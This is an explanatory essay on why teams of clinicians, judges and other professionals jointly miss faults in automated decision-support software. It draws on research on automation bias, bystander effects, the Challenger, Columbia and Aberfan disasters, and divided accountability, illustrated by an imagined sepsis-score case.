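# How groups of professionals overlook the limits of automated decision systems

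## What shared blindness means and how it differs from one person's error

Shared blindness is the failure of a group of trained people to notice a fault or limit in an automated decision system when they had the means to notice it. Such a system is software that makes, scores or recommends a decision about a person or a case. Hospitals use these systems to estimate which patients are getting worse, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Many of them are decision support, which means a professional reads the output and may accept or reject it. This arrangement relies on trained people to catch the software's mistakes, and in a hospital or a court several of them often see the same output.

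In an imagined case, a patient on a surgical ward is recovering from a bowel operation, and software uses the electronic record to score the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At two in the morning the nurse finds the patient breathing fast and types the new rate into a free-text note. The software reads only the numeric field, which still holds the previous afternoon's rate, so the score stays low. The nurse sees the low score and expects the doctor on duty to question it if it looks wrong. An hour later the junior doctor sees it and assumes that a nurse who had just seen the patient would have called if the score did not fit. At eight the consultant, the senior specialist in charge, sees the low score with two colleagues' entries beneath it and assumes it has been checked twice. Nobody has checked it, although the screen showed when the breathing rate in the numeric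 field was recorded, beside the score, all night.

Each of the three professionals relied a little on the software, but the failure came mostly from what each believed about the other two. A study that tested them one at a time would miss this.

### Errors a person can make alone

Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A nurse shows this bias by reading a system's score for a patient without comparing it with the patient's breathing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as an individual's tendency, but add that interface design and an organisation's rules can strengthen or weaken it.

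The bias leads to two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on cockpit-style tasks, defines them by what the software did. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as happened on the ward. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, a judge might detain a defendant because of a high risk score even though the case file shows that the convictions behind the score belong to someone else.

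Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they obey the aid when it is wrong. In the experiment, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students obeyed it 3.92 times on average. The aid still raised the number of correct responses across all 100 events from about 84 to about 89, so anyone who tracked only the total would have judged it a success.

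The participants were undergraduates using a simple simulator, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a ward. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that experts as well as novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this.

### Errors that depend on other people

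Social loafing is making less effort on a task when others share it. Two lawyers checking the same software-generated list of precedents are loafing if each reads faster because the other is reading it too. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, isolated the effect by asking volunteers to shout as loudly as possible while wearing blindfolds and headphones, so they could not tell who else was shouting. When they believed that one other person was shouting with them, they shouted 82% as intensely as they did alone. With five supposed partners, the figure fell to 74%. One explanation the researchers offer is that individuals get neither credit nor blame because nobody can tell how much noise each person in a group made.

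Shouting is very different from reading a chart, because everyone's effort adds to a shout, whereas one alert reader is enough to catch a fault. An experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, which Skitka cites, is a closer comparison. People in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less bound to act because others, or a system, could act. While loafing affects how hard people look for a problem, diffusion can stop them from acting even after they have seen it. For example, the junior doctor might notice the old time beside the breathing rate but not report it, assuming that one of the twenty colleagues who use the same screen already has.

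*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) is the classic demonstration. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and one speaker, who was actually a recording, appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut off. That fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among those who thought four others were. The groups were small (13 students in the smallest and largest conditions), but the drop is steep. The students who stayed put were not indifferent, as many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggest that onlookers divide both the duty and the potential blame among themselves, and that each can assume somebody else is already helping.

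People can leave responsibility to software as they would to another onlooker. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation in a group of 39, so it doesn't show whether the attitude or the errors came first.

Pluralistic ignorance arises when members of a group privately doubt something but each takes the others' silence for agreement. In the standard example, a lecturer invites questions, no one raises a hand, and every confused student concludes that the rest have understood. Three clinicians at a morning handover can make the same mistake if each doubts the sepsis score but assumes from the others' silence that they believe it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the concept, argues that only groups can be in this state, because it consists of a mistake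 that the members share about one another. A single clinician who misreads a colleague has made an individual error.

Whether people can see each other affects how they come to overlook a problem. Darley and Latané's students could not see the other listeners, so they could imagine that help was on its way. In a face-to-face group, people are misled by each other's calm expressions, which they take as evidence that all is well. Both situations occur in a hospital, where the night nurse and the consultant may never meet, while the team on a ward round stands around one bed.

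Silence is poor evidence of agreement. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), a release from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators. Among those who saw colleagues break rules, 47% said they confronted the person and expressed their concern in full, and among those who saw mistakes, 53% said they did. The survey relied on self-reports and asked about colleagues rather than software, and its co-sponsor sells training in difficult conversations. Still, if about half of clinicians hold something back, a colleague with doubts can learn little from the others' silence.

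### When the label applies

"Shared blindness" is a label of convenience. Psychologists and sociologists have published the findings it covers under several names, including the ones above and normalisation of deviance, the gradual redefinition of warning signs as acceptable after nothing bad follows. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. The fault was detectable with the information and skill that people had at the time.
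2. Several people were in a position to detect it.
3. None of them did, or none acted on it.

Detectability rules out faults that lay wholly inside the vendor's code or data, where no clinician or lawyer could have looked. It is also the hardest condition to judge fairly, because once a patient has died, the outdated timestamp beside the breathing rate seems obvious. A fair judgment depends on whether a competent colleague would have had reason to look at it that night.

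Unlike plain automation bias, shared blindness requires several people. A family doctor who works alone and trusts a faulty score makes a serious error, but it is not shared blindness because no group is involved.

The last condition separates blindness from a group's decision to ignore the system. If the staff of a ward find that an alarm is nearly always false and agree to disregard it, that is not blindness, because they have acted on the fault they noticed, wisely or not. Blindness does include cases where people notice a fault but keep using the output as if it were sound.

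It can be hard to tell whether an organisation was blind to a system's errors or chose not to look. Kahn and colleagues list the British Post Office affair as a case of automation bias. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, and in their account, users of the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence against them. But they also quote a researcher who calls the affair a "gross failure of management". Which explanation is right depends on who knew what and when, and this can't be determined from the number of prosecutions.

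### The arithmetic of joint misses

Institutions add a second reviewer because two people should miss less than one. How much less depends on whether they miss the same things.

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of faults. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is p². For example, if each reviewer misses one fault in ten, both will miss the same fault in one case out of a hundred.

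Now let their misses have correlation ρ, which is 0 when one reviewer's miss tells nothing about the other's and 1 when they always miss the same faults. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The joint miss rate is then the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages, p², plus their covariance. Each score has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance is ρp(1 − p), and the joint miss rate is

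p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation ρ | Share of faults both miss | Chance that the second reviewer catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

As the correlation between the two reviewers' errors rises, each reviewer still misses one fault in ten, so an audit of individual performance would not detect the change.

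A third reviewer may not help much either. If three reviewers each missed 10% of faults independently, all three would miss only one fault in a thousand. But suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because about 5.3% of faults show only at the bedside, where no reviewer looks, and each reviewer independently misses 5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 10% of all faults, and two reviewers both miss 5.5%. Adding a third lowers the share that all of them miss only to about 5.3%.

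Loafing and diffusion do harm by lowering each person's chance of acting. Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one of n independent onlookers helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that any one of them does. With five onlookers and P = 0.31, their figure for help by the end of the seizure, the chance is 84%. A lone onlooker helped 85% of the time. The four extra onlookers added nothing because believing that others were present made each person much less likely to help.

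When each reviewer's miss rate (p) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) rise together, adding a second reviewer can leave patients worse off. Suppose two colleagues who rely on each other each miss 20% of faults instead of 10%, with a correlation of 0.5. Both will miss the same fault 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, of the time, which is more than the 10% one careful person would miss alone. These numbers are hypothetical, but in Skitka's simulator a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

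Several things can raise ρ. People with shared training learn the same checks and leave the same gaps, so if nobody taught the ward which fields feed the sepsis score, nobody will think to look at them. A shared screen leaves everyone with the same missing or outdated information. A busy night distracts the whole team at once. Trust in each other's checks does more harm because it makes people less careful when their colleagues have already missed a fault. For example, a consultant relaxes after two colleagues have passed a case, even if both missed a fault in the score.

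The correlation can also fall. If the nurse compares the score's inputs with the chart while the doctor examines the patient without looking at the score, each is likely to catch faults the other misses. With p = 0.1, a correlation of about −0.11 would bring the joint miss rate to zero.

### Kinds of evidence

Theories from the study of accidents explain how organisations overlook warning signs. Analyses of professional duties set out who is supposed to check what once software does part of the work. Experiments with pairs and teams fit the formula best, because the experimenters plant the faults and can count how many each person misses and how many everyone misses. Experiments with individual doctors and judges provide estimates of p but not of ρ. Fieldwork in hospitals and public agencies records what people assume about each other's checks, which error counts cannot show. Records of deployed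 hospital algorithms show how long a fault lasted while many people used the output. Studies of judges with risk scores show how often, and in which cases, they depart from a recommendation. Inquiries and case reports reconstruct single failures in detail, but they start from a fault that was missed, so they cannot show how many similar faults somebody caught.

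## Theories of how organisations overlook warning signs

In the imagined case, the nurse, the junior doctor and the consultant missed an outdated breathing rate over one night. Researchers who study accidents have mostly examined slower failures, in which large organisations carried on despite years of warnings. Barry Turner, Diane Vaughan and Scott Snook each explain how this can happen to competent, well-meaning people. They studied a coal tip, two space shuttles and a pair of helicopters, so applying their explanations to a hospital ward or a court takes some care.

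### Turner's incubation period

Turner, a British sociologist, published his model in a 1976 article and a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. He based it on 84 British government inquiry reports from an eleven-year period, according to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008). He defined a disaster partly by what people had believed beforehand. *It takes hard work to create chaos!* (2022), a blog post on the book, describes the collapse of precautions that a society had accepted as adequate, and people's surprise that the world was not as they had assumed.

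One of his main cases was Aberfan, a Welsh mining village. In 1966 a tip, a heap of coal mine waste, slid down the hillside above the village and covered a school. The slide killed 116 children and 28 adults.

Turner's sequence starts with a normal period, in which people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. The people in charge of mining at Aberfan believed the work was dangerous in many ways but tips were harmless. The National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines, had no tipping policy, and its engineers gave local workers no guidance, according to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*.

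During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. A large tip had slid in 1939 about five miles from Aberfan, and another slide in 1944 left a scar on the mountainside at Aberfan. *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) quotes the official tribunal, which held that nobody should have begun fresh tipping there without a complete survey, boreholes and proper drainage. The local council complained about the danger from coal slurry behind the school. Two of the Board's engineers shared responsibility for the area and were feuding. Neither inspected the tip, although one claimed he had.

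A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the precautions, and the harm follows at once. Rescuers make the first hasty revisions to what everyone believed. In the final stage, an inquiry reports and the organisation revises its beliefs and rules. Turner noticed that this revision makes the failure look simpler than it was. After Aberfan, anyone could say that a tip above a village can slide, but before the disaster the relevant facts were scattered among engineers, councillors and the records of old accidents.

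Events go unnoticed during incubation for several reasons, and Aberfan illustrates two of them. Rigid beliefs within the institution kept people from considering that a tip could be dangerous. The Board also disregarded outsiders because it assumed it understood the risks better than a council did.

Another cause is what Turner called a decoy problem, a real hazard that draws attention away from a worse one. His example is a 1968 rail crash at Hixon in England. An express train hit a lorry that was carrying a 120-ton transformer slowly over a newly installed automatic level crossing, killing 11 people. The haulage company had taken care to avoid electricity arcing from the overhead wire to the load, but never considered that such a long, slow vehicle might still be on the track when a train came.

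Information about a danger can also be spread among several people, with no one person having all of it. Turner called this the variable disjunction of information, in which the parties to a problem cannot all obtain the same facts about it, so each forms a different picture. For example, two architects designed the inside and outside of Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, without coordinating their work. The combination created serious fire risks, and a fire there in 1973 killed 50 people.

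*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, includes his suggestion that organisations coordinate their ordinary work by getting decision-makers to agree to "all neglect the same kinds of consideration". This coordination raises ρ, the correlation between colleagues' misses in the formula for joint misses. For example, a hospital that trains every nurse to respond to the same score makes its nurses more consistent but also more likely to overlook the same patient.

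### Vaughan on the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas escape. A presidential commission found that the American space agency, NASA, had flown for years with damaged O-rings, and that managers had decided the night before to launch despite engineers' objections. Its report suggested that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had broken rules and knowingly taken a risk.

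The American sociologist Vaughan chose the Challenger accident as an example of misconduct, but the evidence changed her mind, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Thirteen months into the project, she checked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all three.

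For example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 after severe O-ring damage, and a manager waived it before every later flight. The commission took the waivers to mean that he had ignored a ban. At NASA, however, a launch constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and supported an exception. The waivers therefore showed that staff had followed procedure.

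Her explanation has three parts. The first, which she calls the production of culture, is that a group of colleagues gradually built a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. The booster's design allowed no O-ring erosion, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight. They treated it as a sign of danger and calculated how much erosion the joint could survive. The damage fell within that margin, so they reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next mission succeeded, and the decision became a precedent. When worse erosion appeared, the engineers began from the new standard instead of the original one.

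The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem when listed together. Some were mixed, because damage on one flight was followed by several flights without any, which suggested that a repair had worked. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from a cause unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers came to regard it as normal for the joint. Vaughan called this whole process the normalisation of deviance.

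The second part, the culture of production, explains why the group kept flying while it studied the problem. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget and judged the shuttle by its efficiency. Engineers and managers had both trained for workplaces where safety competes with cost and schedule, so compromise seemed normal to them. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant an expensive booster sank at sea, whereas O-ring erosion cost little.

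The third part is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and reporting rules keep people from understanding what others know, even when nobody hides anything. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same material had been cut to two pages, covered in ten minutes, and no longer included the doubts. Safety officials relied on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious. People throughout the agency knew about the erosion, but those with the power to intervene heard about it as a problem that experts had already resolved.

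All three parts influenced the decision on the eve of the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by telephone. They followed the customs of a formal review, which gave little weight to concerns without data, and the engineers had little data on cold weather. Managers asked the engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, although they usually had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F (2°C).

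Vaughan concludes that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster". She calls the decision to launch Challenger a mistake because the participants did what their rules, ranks and training required, but started from a false belief about the booster joint that they had formed over years of careful work. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he did not have the rank.

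The "deviance" in her phrase refers in this case to hardware that did not behave as its designers had specified, though the word can suggest staff who cut corners. The staff who came to accept this as normal held meetings, ran calculations and signed forms. A hospital could make the same kind of error and still have a complete audit trail.

### Columbia as a second case

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. Foam loss also violated the design, and Vaughan reports in an article on the accident that debris had hit the shuttle on every mission.

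Her chapter in *NASA Cultures*, a set of papers on the agency's accidents, compares the two disasters. Staff came to treat foam damage as normal even earlier than they had erosion. NASA's planners expected flight to damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so after the first mission in 1981 staff recorded the foam marks as a maintenance problem. Staff had written a series of worried memos about erosion, but they wrote none about foam before the final flight.

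This time the engineers had 16 days, instead of one evening, to raise the alarm. Choo describes three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled all three because they did not think foam could threaten the shuttle, they worried about delay, and the requests had not gone through the proper channels. Structural secrecy alone can't explain this, because a video of the foam strike had circulated throughout the agency.

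Vaughan published her theory in 1996, before the Columbia accident, so she could not have fitted it to that case. But Columbia was not an independent test of the theory, because Vaughan found the same pattern there herself. She joined the staff of the board that investigated the accident and wrote most of the chapter on history as a cause in the board's report.

The failure of NASA's reforms after Challenger is better evidence for Vaughan's theory. The agency tightened its tracking of anomalies and admitted engineers to every level of launch review. But the programmes still funded the safety offices at NASA's centres that were supposed to check them, and budget and schedule pressure returned. If poor procedures were the only cause, better ones should have helped more than they did. Vaughan's theory also locates causes in funding and structure, which would explain why NASA overlooked warning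 signs again.

In the Columbia case, Boeing engineers missed the limits of Crater, a computer model they used to estimate the damage from the foam. Brown, a historian of technology whose paper is also in *NASA Cultures*, argues that they did not know these limits because engineers no longer did such calculations by hand and the computer hid the steps. This is the closest parallel in the spaceflight evidence to ward staff trusting a score without knowing which data fields it uses.

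### Snook's practical drift

Erosion became acceptable at NASA because engineers kept revising the official standard. In other organisations, the written rules stay the same while daily work moves away from them. Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational scholar, called this practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and defined it as "the slow and steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure" (quoted in *It takes hard work to create chaos!*).

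His case is the shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by two US Air Force F-15 fighters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died. The fighter pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi aircraft, and the controllers responsible for the airspace, who were aboard an American radar plane, did not intervene.

Several local habits had made this possible. Orders required aircraft to change radio frequency when they entered the restricted zone, but the helicopter crews usually kept the frequency they had used outside it. The fighters were on a different one, so the two groups could not hear each other. The helicopters also used a single electronic identification code throughout their flights, while the fighter pilots expected a different code inside the zone. The controllers in the radar plane had become lax about tracking helicopters, which flew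 low and often disappeared behind mountains. When the lead fighter pilot flew past and misidentified the helicopters, his wingman radioed that he saw two aircraft. The leader took this as agreement, although the wingman had not confirmed what type they were.

Snook's mechanism works in steps:

1. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others.
2. On most days the units hardly depend on each other, so some rules seem to cost time and achieve nothing. Each unit adapts them to its own work, and nothing goes wrong.
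3. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules.
4. An unusual event makes the units depend on each other again, and their separate habits no longer fit together.

The third step distinguishes drift from ordinary sloppiness. A helicopter crew that stayed on its old frequency would have been safe if everyone else had known it had. Choo describes a related theory by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which practice moves towards the edge of what is safe because workers look for the easiest way to do the job and managers press for lower costs.

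### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All three theories start from catastrophes, and knowing the outcome changes which facts look important. Vaughan found this bias in the Challenger inquiry. Of the 15 working engineers on the call on the eve of the launch, the commission heard from the seven who opposed flying and from none of those who supported it. A 1977 memo called "no change" to the booster design unacceptable, but the commission quoted it as saying that the design itself was unacceptable. The memo's writer later joined the team that made the changes he had proposed.

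Reconstructing the full record in order, as Vaughan did, removes some of the bias, but not the bias that comes from choosing a case that ended in failure. *Barry Turner* reports that Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, pointed out that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. In Vaughan's own evidence, more than 700 shuttle parts carried the same official rating for the consequences of failure. NASA's engineers described risks and anomalies as acceptable on many components besides the boosters, and most of those accepted risks never destroyed a shuttle.

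Staff therefore often accept known flaws, and deaths rarely follow. Nobody can tell from two accidents how much accepting a flaw raises the chance of a death. A fair test would compare accepted flaws that later caused harm with flaws that staff accepted just as readily but that caused none. In a hospital, that would mean reviewing accepted faults in a scoring system whether or not a patient had died.

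### Power or culture

Perrow is best known for *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave no slack for recovery. He did not count Challenger among these. He thought Vaughan was wrong to explain it by culture rather than power, because managers responsible for the schedule had used their authority over engineers who were worried about the joint.

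Silbey (2009) argues in *Taming Prometheus* that talk of "safety culture" obscures the different interests and unequal authority within an organisation. She adds that it tends to direct attention to the lowest-level workers, who end up responsible for the consequences. For example, a hospital that blames its "culture" for a missed fault may retrain the nurses without scrutinising the executive who bought the software and cut staff.

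There is good evidence that managers' power over engineers does not by itself explain the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had accepted erosion in their own analyses in earlier years, and they had once obtained a two-month launch delay, so they were not powerless. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had reached the earlier decisions together. But her chapter in *NASA Cultures* reports that engineers in both accidents fell silent after managers discouraged and intimidated them. In the Columbia case, managers held engineers to the rules about proper channels while relying on one influential colleague's opinion instead of data. Roger Boisjoly, who had objected most vigorously to the Challenger launch, told Vaughan that she made him and his colleagues "sound like puppets".

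Culture seems to better explain the years in which nearly everyone accepted the erosion, which was a shared blindness. On the eve of the launch, several engineers saw a danger and said so, but people above them decided to proceed. Power seems to explain that decision better than shared blindness does.

The two camps also agree more than the argument suggests. Turner wrote that powerful groups decide which hazards an organisation recognises. In a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, Perrow accepted that the vast majority of disasters have organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes.

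### Organisations that stay alert

Another group of researchers asked why some dangerous workplaces have so few accidents. They call these workplaces high-reliability organisations, and nuclear power stations are a standard example. Todd La Porte, a political scientist and the third contributor to *NASA Cultures*, says such organisations need deep technical competence, strict quality checks and spare capacity, and must let decisions move away from the centre. They also need to reward people for finding and reporting errors, without assigning blame. Outside watchers, such as legislative committees and investigating boards, help to maintain these conditions.

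If La Porte is right, organisations can resist the tendencies towards incubation and drift. Nearly every item on his list counters a problem that the theories describe. Rewarding people for reporting errors brings events that conflict with accepted beliefs to light before they accumulate, and outside watchers can notice drift because they have not absorbed the local standard of what is acceptable.

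But this research has the opposite selection problem, because it selects organisations with good records, which can be the result of luck. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, and the commission found that this success had strengthened the belief that the shuttle was ready for routine operation. An observer in 1985 might have taken the agency's layered, adversarial launch reviews as signs of high reliability. La Porte also acknowledges that researchers know least about how organisations keep up such habits over decades. A hospital that watches a new scoring system closely in its first month may find it harder to keep doing so in the fifth year, after most of the original team has left.

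### What the theories predict for decision support

Applied to professionals who share an automated score or recommendation, the theories lead to different expectations, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Theory | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's incubation | Contrary cases accumulate for months, and outsiders such as patients or defendants complain before staff do | Harm comes without earlier warnings, or staff act promptly on outside complaints |
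| Vaughan's normalisation | Staff investigate wrong outputs, find each one tolerable, and accept larger errors over time, with their paperwork in order | Tolerance stays the same or shrinks as errors recur |
| Snook's drift | Each profession drops checks that seldom matter and assumes that the others still do theirs | Practice matches the protocol, or each profession knows what the others have dropped |
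| Perrow's emphasis on power | Junior staff notice faults, and people responsible for costs or targets keep the system running | Objections from juniors change decisions about as often as objections from seniors |
| High-reliability research | Sites that reward error reports find faults sooner than other sites with the same software | Both kinds of site miss the same faults for equally long |

Drift and normalisation could work together in the case of the sepsis score on the imagined ward. Suppose the protocol requires nurses to enter the breathing rate in the numeric field every four hours. On quiet nights they drift into typing it in a note instead, because that is quicker and the doctors read the notes. This does no harm while doctors examine the patients. Meanwhile, the hospital's safety committee reviews several low scores in patients who turned out to be ill. It finds that another clinician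 caught each case in time, so it normalises the errors and records the score as safe for use alongside clinical judgement. But the committee is counting on bedside checks that the doctors have started to skip because they trust the score.

Professionals who use risk scores get less feedback than NASA's engineers did. The engineers could inspect the O-rings after a flight and measure the erosion, but a wrong risk score often leaves nothing to inspect. If a court releases a man whom the software rated as low risk and he commits no crime, the score may have been right, or it may have been wrong and he happened not to offend. Vaughan's process depends on people seeing anomalies and then explaining them away. Turner's account of events that nobody notices is likely to fit better where errors leave so little trace.

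The theories also differ on the obvious remedy, a required second signature. According to Turner's theory, it adds little if both signatories hold the same beliefs about the software. If Snook is right, signing is likely to become a habit, and the first checker is likely to relax because there is a second. If power is the main problem, the signature helps only when the second person can stop the process without being penalised.

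In *The Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare Delivery* (2010), the American medical ethicist John Banja applied Vaughan's idea to clinical practice and described why health workers break rules. Some think a rule is pointless or slows them down. Others never learned it properly, or find that new technology has disrupted the routine it belonged to. Some break it for the good of a particular patient, or believe they are skilled enough not to need it. Colleagues who see this are afraid to speak up, and managers soften bad news when they report it to their superiors.

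Most of these reasons apply to decision support. For example, a nurse may silence an alert because the last twenty were false alarms, and a doctor who has never seen the manual may not know that the score is not based on free text.

In Banja's version of the theory, clinicians know they are breaking a rule and have a justification ready, whereas Vaughan's engineers believed they were complying. Hospitals should therefore check for the two problems in different ways. An audit that compares behaviour with the protocol can catch the nurse who silences alerts, but not the safety committee, which followed its protocol throughout. Finding the committee's mistake would require comparing the scores with patients' outcomes and asking whether the original standard would have allowed the errors the committee now accepts.

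## Divided responsibility between professionals and the system

The safety committee and the doctors in the imagined hospital shared the work of checking the sepsis score but never agreed on who would do which part. Decision support usually involves at least four parties. A developer builds the software, a buyer chooses it, a manager writes the rules for its use, and a user acts on the output.

### Why each party expects another to check

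Decision support depends on a long series of human choices. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) groups them into choices about which decisions to support, how to produce the output and what to do with it. The choices include which data sources to use, what period the data should cover and how to clean the data, and a nurse who reads the finished score sees almost none of them.

Suppose the developer of the sepsis score built it on data from hospitals where nurses entered the breathing rate in the numeric field every four hours. The manual states this, and the developer expects each hospital to check whether its own records match. The hospital's buyers see good test results, so they treat accuracy as settled and negotiate over price and security. The ward manager assumes that the buyers examined the product, and tells staff to use it alongside their clinical judgement. The nurse assumes that the hospital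 would not put an untested score on every screen. Each belief is reasonable, because nobody has the time, data or access to repeat everyone else's work. But nobody has checked whether the hospital's nurses record the breathing rate every four hours, including overnight.

Formal duties often leave the same gap in responsibility. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes legal liability, the clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to monitor the system, and the vendor's duty to keep it accurate. It finds that none of the four is specified in enough detail. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

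The people who answer for a decision often had no say in the choice of software. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) point out that managers expect users to decide faster with the software and to test suggestions they may only partly understand. They distinguish responsibility, the obligation to do a task, from accountability, the liability for making sure somebody does it. A manager can delegate responsibility but usually not accountability. With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed a prototype tool that maps who is responsible for what and highlights "responsibility vacuums".

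Doctors disagree about who is responsible when they use AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of junior doctors thought the clinician alone was responsible when a patient was harmed after AI was used. Another 24% thought the clinician and hospital should share responsibility, and 21% the clinician and developer. None would hold the developer solely responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

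Patients also rely on someone else to check. One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interview studies, believed that "the doctor always has the responsibility to be checking for you".

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that because many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who knew nothing of the fault, while blaming the whole organisation treats a clerk who objected the same as one who caused the harm.

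Thompson preferred to judge each person separately. On this view, people are responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the harm, unless they were compelled or had a good excuse for not knowing. The involvement of many others does not reduce anyone's responsibility. A buyer of the sepsis score therefore cannot escape blame by arguing that another buyer would have chosen it too.

Ignorance is a harder excuse to judge, because dividing the work leaves everyone ignorant of something. The developer did not know how the nurses recorded breathing rates, and the nurses did not know which field the software read. Each may have a good excuse when judged alone, although together they knew enough to find the fault. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson put more emphasis on making particular people answerable in advance for how an organisation is designed. In the hospital,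 that would mean making someone responsible for comparing the manual with practice on the wards.

### Software that settles doubts but cannot answer for them

A score also hides the doubts behind it. In 1958, the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption, which occurs when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann used the idea to separate responsibility from accountability. In his terms, people take responsibility when they absorb uncertainty on behalf of others, and they are accountable when others can blame them for a mistake.

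Besio, Fedtke and colleagues apply this distinction to software in *Algorithmic responsibility without accountability*. They argue that algorithms absorb uncertainty and so take responsibility in Luhmann's sense, but nobody can hold an algorithm accountable for an error. For example, the sepsis software turns a nine-hour-old breathing rate, two missing blood tests and a normal temperature into the word "low". A junior doctor who gave the same verdict would absorb the same uncertainty, but the consultant could ask her how sure she was and hold her to the answer. Even at NASA, where doubts were lost from the charts as information moved up the hierarchy, a senior manager could have telephoned the engineer who first raised them.

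*Why Organization Matters in "Algorithmic Discrimination"* (Schwarting and Ulbricht, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of decision rule. A conditional rule has the form "if A, then B", such as detaining every defendant who scores above seven. Under such a rule, accountability for unfair treatment lies with the data and the algorithm. A purposive rule sets a goal, such as protecting the public, and lets the decision-maker choose how to reach it. Accountability then covers the whole process of selecting information. This argument is conceptual, and how well it fits depends on what an organisation does with the system's output.

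One example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Judges treat its score as one piece of information among many and tend to play down its importance. This protects their independence, but it also means that when a score is wrong, the developer can point to the judge's decision and the judge can say the score hardly mattered.

### The moral crumple zone

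Responsibility that many people shared before an accident often falls on one person afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

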